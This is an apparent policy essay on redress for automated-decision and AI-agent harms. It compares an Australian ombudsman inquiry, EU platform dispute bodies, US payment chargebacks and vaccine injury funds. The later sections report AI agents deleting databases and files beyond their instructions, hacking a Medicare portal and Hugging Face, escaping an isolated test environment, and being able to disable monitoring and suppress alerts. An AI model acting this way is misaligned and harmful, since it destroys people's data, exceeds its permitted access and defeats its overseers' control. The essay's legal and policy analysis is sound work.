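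The penalties began to return that same month. Duggan (2026), the head of DEWR, had promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that no provision would resume until testing showed that it complied with the law. On 26 October DEWR restarted cancellations for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks, and suspensions for people who refuse a job. It expects to restart the rest in early 2027, after adding human decision-makers. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) and other welfare groups objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that DEWR had left many of their questions unanswered. The Centre said that more than 80,000 payments had been cancelled under these rules in one year before the pause.

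### Compared with a court

DEWR had paused the cancellations seven months before the Ombudsman announced his investigation, so he neither found this fault nor stopped it. His work produced a public explanation of what had happened and put pressure on DEWR over how it treated the victims.

The ombudsman was reasonably quick. His first report came six months after he announced the investigation, while the Robodebt test cases took nine months to make the government give in. He also did not need a claimant. In Robodebt the government cancelled one nurse's debt to avoid a ruling, but settling with one person would not have ended an ombudsman's inquiry. He read emails between the two agencies and reviewed recordings of officials' interviews with job seekers, which someone bringing a judicial review would struggle to obtain.

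But an ombudsman of this kind can only make recommendations. DEWR accepted all the recommendations in his first report, including one to issue the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards that Parliament had required in the same 2022 law. More than four years after the law passed, DEWR is still considering responses to its September 2026 public consultation on a draft. A court could have ordered DEWR to comply. It could also have declared all 985 cancellations invalid, which might have made it hard for DEWR to ask which people would have lost their payments anyway.

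The repayments were not especially fast either. Robodebt refunds began eight months after that scheme stopped, for almost 400 times as many people.

### Outside referees for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act covers far more automated decisions. Platforms such as Facebook and TikTok use software to remove posts and restrict accounts, making billions of these decisions a year. Under the Act, users can complain to the platform, which may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Since February 2024, Article 21 has also let them take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. People who reported a post can do the same if the platform left it up.

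The dispute body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It must be free or almost free for users, and the platform pays most of the cost. Users who lose do not have to cover the platform's expenses unless they acted in obvious bad faith. Platforms must take part in good faith, but the decision does not bind them.

In the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. Like the American health insurers' reversal rates, this is not an error rate, because the disputes cover only a tiny share of the platforms' decisions.

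Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, has had trouble getting platforms to comply with its decisions. It reported in 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of about 1,500 rulings, but this included default decisions, which it issues when a platform fails to hand over the disputed post. Default decisions stop platforms from winning by withholding evidence, but because platforms can ignore them, they may do little more than count against the platform in a report.

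A ruling also covers only one post. If a filter wrongly removes every post that mentions a certain medicine, a user who complains may get her post back while the filter keeps removing other people's.

### Banks that have to pay first

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its rules, Regulation E, protect people whose accounts show a wrong or unauthorised electronic payment. The customer has 60 days from the bank statement to report it, and the bank then has ten business days to investigate. The bank can take up to 45 days in total, or 90 for most debit card purchases, but it must first put the disputed money back in the account, where the customer can spend it during the investigation. If the bank finds no error, it must explain why in writing before it takes the money back. In a dispute over whether the customer authorised a payment, the bank has to prove that she did.

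A rule like Regulation E changes who bears the cost of delay. Suppose a benefits agency cuts 1,000 people's payments by $1,500 each, all of them complain, and 600 turn out to be right. If the agency takes six months to decide, those 600 people go without a total of $900,000 for half a year. Under a rule like Regulation E, they would have the money within two weeks. The agency would also have temporarily paid $600,000 to the other 400, which would give it a financial reason to investigate quickly. It would fail to recover some of that $600,000, since people who depend on benefits may have spent it.

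Credit and debit cards add a second mechanism, the chargeback. A customer who was charged twice, or never received the goods, complains to her own bank. That bank takes the money back from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence, and if the banks cannot agree, the card network decides. The customer never has to find the shop, sue it or collect from it. Mastercard has estimated that there were about 260 million chargebacks worldwide in 2025, far more than the number of cases any court or tribunal handles.

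Card networks also count how many chargebacks each shop receives. A shop whose disputes exceed a small share of its sales faces fines and can lose the right to accept cards. Shops therefore have a reason to fix billing faults, even though each customer complains only about her own bill.

The protection depends on how the bank classifies the payment. Regulation E generally doesn't cover customers whom a fraudster tricked into sending money themselves, because they authorised the transfer. Even when a customer reports a payment as unauthorised, the bank can decide that the customer is mistaken. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that three of the largest banks refunded 62 per cent of disputed payments on Zelle, a bank-owned instant payment service, in 2019 but 38 per cent in 2023. Customers who miss an unauthorised payment because they don't read their statements get no refund.

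### A fund that does not ask who was at fault

In the 1980s, lawsuits over the side effects of childhood vaccines drove several manufacturers out of the business. Fearing shortages, Congress created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986. It is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. Injured people must claim from the programme before they can sue a manufacturer. They file against the health secretary in a federal court in Washington, where officials called special masters decide the cases.

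Claimants to the vaccine injury programme don't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong, but they do have to show that the vaccine caused the injury. To simplify this, the programme uses a table of injuries and time periods. If a listed injury began within the listed time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For injuries outside the table, claimants need medical experts. The programme usually pays the lawyers' fees for a reasonable claim even if it fails.

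By 2025 people had filed about 28,000 claims. Special masters had decided roughly 25,000 of them, and a little under half of those led to compensation. The programme had paid out more than $5 billion, or over $400,000 per successful claim, including lawyers' fees. About 60 per cent of awards came from settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine was responsible.

The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program is much slower than Congress intended. The law gives a special master 240 days to decide a claim, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken years. The program uses a table of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines, which was meant to avoid arguments about causation. Many more claims now involve injuries that the table does not cover or adults vaccinated against flu, so the parties argue about causation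 anyway.

The programme has shown that it can decide a common question for a large group. More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Instead of holding a separate trial for each family, the special masters heard a few test cases on each theory of causation. By 2010 they had rejected the claims in every test case because the evidence did not support a link. The process took about eight years.

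A similar fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, has done far worse. It covers injuries from COVID-19 vaccines, and the health department decides claims itself. Claimants have one year to file, the programme does not pay their lawyers, and no court can review the decision. By mid-2025, people had filed around 14,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and fewer than 100 had received any money. The comparison is imperfect, because many claims were still undecided and others may have had no merit. But the two funds pay for similar injuries, and the main differences are procedural.

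### The four designs side by side

| | Ombudsman (Australian cancellations) | EU dispute bodies | US payment rules and chargebacks | US vaccine fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The ombudsman or a complainant | The user | The customer | The injured person |
| Who pays | Government | Mostly the platform | The bank or the shop | A tax on vaccines |
| Speed | Six months to the first report, ten to the second | 90 days, or 180 if complex | 10 business days, or longer after a provisional credit | 240 days in law, years in practice |
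| Volume | 964 people in one investigation | Over 1,800 disputes on three platforms in half a year | About 260 million chargebacks in 2025 | About 28,000 claims since 1988 |
| Success rate | 63% of those affected repaid | 52% of closed cases | 38% of disputed Zelle payments at three banks | Just under half of decided claims |
| Pays people who do not claim | Yes, in part | No | No | No |

Only the Australian figure, 63 per cent, is close to a correction rate, because DEWR had a list of everyone affected by that rule. The others are success rates among people who claimed. The Australian figure still covers only one provision and leaves out losses beyond the missing benefit.

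### Weak powers, captured referees and small awards

Some of these bodies can only recommend because legislatures chose not to give them binding powers. Critics say such bodies are too weak, and the unfinished Digital Protections Framework supports that view. In Britain, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service binds the firm if the customer accepts it. That helped customers recover money for payment protection insurance, which banks had sold to millions of people who did not need it or could not claim on it. The regulator also told banks to follow the ombudsman's approach in later cases and to consider customers who had not complained. The banks challenged this in court and lost in 2011. Firms paid out about £38 billion, mostly to people who claimed.

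A similar complaint is that rulings set no binding precedent, so one dispute body need not agree with another's ruling on a post. But the British insurance case suggests that it matters more whether somebody can order a deployer to apply one ruling to all similar customers.

The objection that these bodies can be captured, meaning influenced by the organisations they scrutinise, is harder to answer. The royal commission on Robodebt found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office during its earlier investigation of that scheme. In the later case, Anderson commented on DEWR's draft repayment plan at its request but declined to endorse it, which left him free to criticise the result. In the vaccine programme, the health secretary is the defendant in every claim and can also change the table of presumed injuries, so a secretary hostile to vaccines or to claimants could tilt the results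 either way.

Funding may also threaten a dispute body's independence. Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that company-made bodies like the Oversight Board can make individual decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify the company's power to make the rules. On that view, a certified body is an improvement because public law creates it and a regulator can withdraw its certificate. Its fees may even favour users, because the platform pays them regardless of who wins. Since the user chooses the body, one that often sided with platforms could lose business.

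Awards are also often small. Between 2003 and 2020, Centrelink, the Australian benefits service, used an unlawful method to work out when people had earned their income. The compensation scheme, described in TasCOSS's *Australian Government*, pays A$200 on a debt of A$1,000 and never more than A$600. Applications close on 29 January 2027. The American vaccine fund has capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 since 1986, and inflation has removed more than half of the cap's value.

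The usual argument for small payments is that one reaching most people can do more than a large one reaching few. DEWR's average payment of A$1,445, made to 63 per cent of those affected, works out at about A$900 for each person wronged. A lawsuit that won A$10,000 each for 5 per cent of them would average A$500. But somebody evicted after four weeks without income has lost far more than A$1,445, and an average hides that. A flat payment works better as a first instalment, with a way to claim the rest.

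### What goes with a high correction rate

Deployers tend to repay more people when they pay from their own records than when they ask people for information first. DEWR repaid almost two-thirds of one group from its records. When it asked the rest for information, about one in six responded. Robodebt's automatic refunds fit the same pattern. A deployer can only pay this way if it logs which rule it applied to whom, and its records do not show some harms, such as a lost tenancy.

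If people have to claim, it helps when the other side loses something by being slow. Provisional credit does this for bank customers. The 240-day limit in the vaccine programme and the 90-day limit on Medicare appeals did not, because claimants got no money when the deadline passed. A presumption like the vaccine table's also helps, at least while most injuries fit the table. The equivalent for an automated system would be to presume that a refusal was wrong if an audit had found a fault in the rule that produced it.

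Independence seems to matter mostly for deciding what counts as an error. DEWR could calculate each person's lost benefit, but it defined the victims narrowly, and an outsider had to point this out publicly.

None of the four designs is good at finding a fault that victims can't see. A bank customer can see a wrong payment on her statement, but the 964 Australians had no way of knowing that the law required one more decision. The Ombudsman advises agencies to test a system against the legislation at the start, at regular intervals, and whenever they modify it. In 2022 the law changed but DEWR's software did not, so the test for modified systems would not have taken place. A rule that also required a test whenever Parliament amended the statute could have caught the error before the first cancellation.

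## Which forms of redress fit harms caused by AI agents?

The 964 Australians whose payments were cut off unlawfully each had a decision on file, so officials could list them. People harmed by an AI agent may have no such decision, and so no ruling for a tribunal to overturn. The agent may instead have bought the wrong ticket, emailed the wrong person or deleted somebody else's files while working for its user.

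### Who was involved when an agent deleted a database

PocketOS sells booking software to car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's whole customer database, including the backups, with one command to its cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Anthropic had developed the model, Cursor had built it into a coding tool, PocketOS had used the tool, and Railway had accepted the command. The rental firms were not at fault, but they lost their customer records and three months of reservations, as eDiscovery Today's *Claude AI Agent Deletes* (2026) describes. Drivers collecting cars had probably never heard of any of these four companies.

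A deletion does less harm if a copy survives somewhere the agent cannot reach. Reports conflict on what PocketOS recovered. eDiscovery Today reports that the founder, Jer Crane, confirmed the data's recovery within days, but IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) reports that the company restored a three-month-old backup and still had significant gaps. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he got them back only because the storage service Dropbox had kept earlier versions outside Claude's reach. An email or payment sent by an agent is much harder to reverse than a deletion with a surviving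 copy.

People also have no time to step in. Cross describes a September incident in which an agent deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although its instructions limited it to a test copy.

When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record". But a language model writes such an explanation afterwards and can be wrong about why something happened, so a log of the commands is better evidence.

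### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one government health body and turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. It hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

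Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to describe what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

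OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the breach 83 days after it happened. The company took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, yet it learned of the breach from the company responsible. An ordinary person would have even less chance of discovering one.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and it apologised for the breach and its slow response. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that five months after the breach, it was still unclear whether anyone had broken Australian law. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised, and possibly nobody at OpenAI did.

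Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. A planned regulator would fine companies that do not notify the government quickly. A reporting duty would have shortened the 29 days after OpenAI noticed the breach, but not the 54 days before. A fine would not reimburse Services Australia for investigating and repairing the portal.

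### What courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot that only gave advice. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. After he travelled, the airline refused to give him the discount. Fifteen months after the conversation, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-disputes tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The case was fairly easy because Moffatt was the airline's own customer and had a screenshot.

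A shopping agent has led to a harder case. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can find products on Amazon and buy them for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not allow this, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. A trial judge blocked the assistant in March 2026, reasoning that a user's consent could not replace Amazon's, according to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. A federal appeals court lifted the block in August. The appeals court let its own decision stand in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

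The statute punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without permission. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court read this to mean a person and held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person", so the user was the one gaining access. The result depended on how Perplexity had built the product. *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) explains that the assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, while only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers.

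The court acknowledged that there was almost no case law on responsibility for AI agents, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. If judges extended the reasoning to other kinds of claim, victims would have to pursue the user, who may not have known what the agent was doing and may have little money. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for those users.

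Two more lawsuits concern an OpenAI test in which the company's agents escaped an isolated environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California alleges that about 700 agents took 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

Two suits over the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents ask courts to order changes to OpenAI's practices, though Hugging Face brought neither. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, sued in September, saying the incident diverted its staff and resources. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group wants an injunction against development practices that let agents cause harm outside the company. California's attorney general sued in November, arguing that OpenAI's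 practices are a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up its profits from those practices. He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state's suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

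Suits seeking injunctions or penalties paid to the state could protect future victims, but PYMNTS points out that a hacked company ordinarily pays for its own clean-up, and neither remedy would change that. Lotz notes that a 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A claimant still has to prove that the defendant did something wrong and that this wrongdoing caused her loss.

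### The law that applies now

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, and whose authorized acts bind that principal. An AI system is not a person, so courts tend to treat it as its user's equipment, but the contracts it makes can bind the user in a similar way. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can make a binding contract even if no human looks at the terms. The Act lets a person undo an error she made while dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to correct it. Its drafters had in mind people who mistype an order, and the provision does not clearly cover an error by the person's own software.

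A user bound to a bad purchase can try to recover the loss from the company that supplied the agent, but the outcome depends largely on their contract, which may well cap the company's liability. People with no contract usually have to sue for negligence and show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused the loss. In the PocketOS case, each of the four companies could blame another. The rental firms would also face the rule against claims for purely financial loss. Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that because AI has no intentions, courts should judge the people and companies behind it by objective standards such as reasonable care. American plaintiffs are already suing chatbot companies for negligence and failure to warn, though the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes the theories as untested.

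The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, and it counts software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or a remote server. The injured person does not need to have bought the product. She has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once she has shown it to be likely. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

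The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the destruction of private data. It excludes purely financial loss and data used for work, and only individuals can claim, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. Agents released earlier stay under the 1985 directive unless a later modification is substantial enough to make them new products. The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product.

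In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who lose only money therefore rely on each country's ordinary law.

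### Twenty thousand wrong flights

Suppose a travel company has an agent that books flights. After an update, the agent takes the date from a server in a time zone where it is already tomorrow, and 20,000 American users who book in the evening get tickets for one day later than they wanted. The tickets are non-refundable and cost $400 on average, or $8 million in total.

American rules require airlines to either hold a fare for 24 hours or let customers cancel without charge within that time, if they book directly with the airline at least a week before the flight. If 8,000 of the 20,000 users spot the mistake in time, the other 12,000 are left with useless tickets that cost $4.8 million in total.

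Most affected customers would probably call their bank, but a chargeback suits this case badly. The airline sold exactly the ticket that the agent ordered, so if the bank took the money back, the airline would be paying for the travel company's mistake. The bank may also refuse, because American rules generally treat a debit payment as authorised if it comes from someone to whom the customer gave her card. How that rule applies to software is unsettled. Chargebacks would work much better if the travel company sold the tickets itself, because customers would then be disputing payments to the travel company, and thousands of disputes would threaten its right to take cards.

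A class action has a good chance of establishing common proof, because one faulty update caused every wrong booking and company records show what each user paid. But an arbitration clause in the terms users accepted at signup would probably keep them out of court. The claims would be harder to group if the agent had instead misread each request differently.

The travel company could fix the problem faster than any court. It has both the request and the booking, so it could list every case in which the dates differ and refund those users without waiting for complaints. But it might not want to refund $4.8 million voluntarily, and nobody outside the company has the list. A regulator or ombudsman with the right powers could demand the records and order refunds, but few countries have one that covers travel software.

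### A stranger's deleted files

Suppose a marketing firm tells its agent to free up storage space. The agent finds a password in an old document, uses it to log in to another company's storage service, and deletes the files of a translator who has never heard of the firm. She loses twelve years of family photographs and her business accounts.

She doesn't know whom to sue. The storage service's records show a login with a valid password, but not who logged in. A court can order the service to hand over what it knows, but she would need a lawyer, and the records might lead only to a cloud provider's address. EU data protection law helps her a little. It counts the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach, and the storage company may have to tell her about it, though the notice need not identify the agent.

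If she finds the marketing firm, it can say it never told the agent to use other people's passwords. She could reply that a careful firm would have limited what the agent could reach. The storage company can blame whoever leaked the password, and the developer can blame the firm. American anti-hacking law fits poorly because it generally requires intentional access. If the Perplexity ruling applied, the firm would count as the one that gained access, but it didn't know this was happening.

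In the EU, the Product Liability Directive would let her claim compensation from the agent's developer without proving carelessness. It would cover the photographs but not the business accounts, and lost photographs have little market value. She would also have to show that the agent's use of a stranger's password was a defect in the product.

| Route | 20,000 wrong flights | A stranger's deleted files |
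|---|---|---|
| Class action | Strong on common proof, but an arbitration clause may block it | One victim, so no class |
| Human review | Works if the company compares requests with bookings | No decision to review |
| Chargeback | Puts the cost on the airline unless the travel company sold the ticket | She paid nothing to the firm |
| Ombudsman | Could get everyone refunded if the law gave it the power | Could trace the agent more cheaply than a lawsuit |
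| Product Liability Directive | Does not cover a purely financial loss | Covers the photographs only |
| No-fault fund | Pays if the ticket does not match the request | Pays even if nobody traces the firm |

### How visible are the existing remedies?

Users and other people harmed by an AI agent might not need a court if agents came with an undo function and a way to complain. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for such features in 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Forty documents clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 clearly described some record of its activity. Only six clearly described a check before a consequential action, and only two clearly described a way to undo or repair one.

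Only one document clearly described how someone could contest what an agent had done, and it was a paper on AI design in general, not on a working agent. Another 28 mentioned the subject but gave too little detail. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents likely to contain technical detail, and one person did the coding, so the counts do not show how common these features are. Companies may also have complaints procedures that they do not publish, but the translator would have no way to find and use them.

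The researchers think the gap is worst for people who did not delegate anything to the agent. They argue that these people need to be told that an agent acted and which organisation is responsible, and to be given a reference number for the action.

### Action logs and agent identification

An action log records each step an agent takes and the permission it relied on. Google published a payment protocol in September 2025 that works similarly. A user digitally signs a statement of what the agent may buy, which can be compared with the final order. In the flights case, comparing a signed request for 10 June with a ticket for 11 June would quickly settle the dispute.

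But the travel company, which is the defendant, would hold the log. Agents can also interfere with records. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress alerts. An independent keeper could hold a copy that neither the agent nor the company can alter, much as Dropbox held the professor's notes. However, a complete record of what an agent did for a user would include the user's messages, purchases and passwords, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that logging can turn into surveillance. They suggest giving each party only the entries it needs. For example, a translator asking about one deletion does not need to see the marketing firm's other work.

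She can't use the log unless she can find its owner. Researchers including Alan Chan have proposed that agents carry an identifier linked to a responsible person or company, like a number plate. The storage service's records would then show which firm's agent had logged in. Perplexity declined to use a similar label that would have let Amazon recognise its assistant. Identification has a drawback for users, because a website that can recognise agents can also shut out those that compete with its own services.

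Labels have a more basic problem, which is that the most harmful agents are the least likely to identify themselves. OpenAI's agent entered Hugging Face with stolen credentials, and a login with a stolen password looks like one by the account's owner. A website could refuse unlabelled software only if it recognised it as software. Labels would therefore help mostly with accidents involving agents that use their own accounts.

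### Reversal windows

A reversal window is a period during which someone can cancel an agent's action at no cost. This works well for deleted files. If the storage service kept them for 30 days, the translator could restore everything herself without needing to know who was responsible. In a similar accident in March 2026, an agent deleted an online course company's database, and the company's cloud provider restored the data within about a day, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The drawbacks are some extra storage and a delay for people who need data erased at once, for example for privacy.

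For flights, the cancellation window has to be short, because an airline cannot resell a seat while the customer can still cancel. A short window helps only customers who check their bookings, and people use agents to avoid checking. In the example, 12,000 of the 20,000 missed the 24-hour limit.

A check before payment might do better. Suppose the agent makes 10 million bookings a year and shows every user the date and price for 20 seconds before paying. That takes about 56,000 hours of users' time, worth $1.1 million at $20 an hour. If half of the 20,000 affected users noticed the wrong date, the check would prevent $4 million of bad bookings. That estimate is probably too high, because people who approve thousands of correct bookings stop reading them. Shi and DiFranzo recommend saving such checks for actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, and letting agents take other actions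 without them.

### Insurance and compensation funds

If companies had to insure the agents they deploy, as drivers insure cars, victims could collect compensation even when the company is small. Insurers would also charge more for agents with loose permissions, which would give companies a reason to tighten them. A commercial policy can easily cover the $4.8 million claim from the 12,000 travellers.

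Insuring AI agents is risky because the losses may all occur at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the firms' mistakes are independent, the total will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. But if every firm uses the same model and one bad update makes them all fail, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but an insurer that has prepared for $20 million goes bankrupt. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Compulsory insurance would need either a government guarantee for extreme losses or a cap on each victim's payment.

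A compensation fund can help when nobody can identify the agent. The European Parliament suggested one for robots in 2017. In Britain, insurers jointly finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the translator while it looked for the marketing firm, and then recover the money from the firm.

For the flights, the fund could compare the request with the ticket and pay the difference. A levy of 48 cents on each of 10 million bookings would raise $4.8 million. A flat levy would make careful companies subsidise careless ones, so the fund should charge more to companies whose agents cause more claims, as card networks do with shops. A levy on each subscription or sale would also have missed the agents that entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, because they were OpenAI's internal ones.

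The vaccine fund spends years on disputes about causation, and a fund for AI agents would have the same problem. The translator can prove that her files were deleted in a few seconds. That points to software, but a human hacker's script or a fault in the storage service would look the same. If the fund required proof that an AI agent was responsible, it would turn away most victims of untraced agents. If it did not, it would become general insurance against lost data, and AI companies would object to paying for damage done by ordinary hackers.
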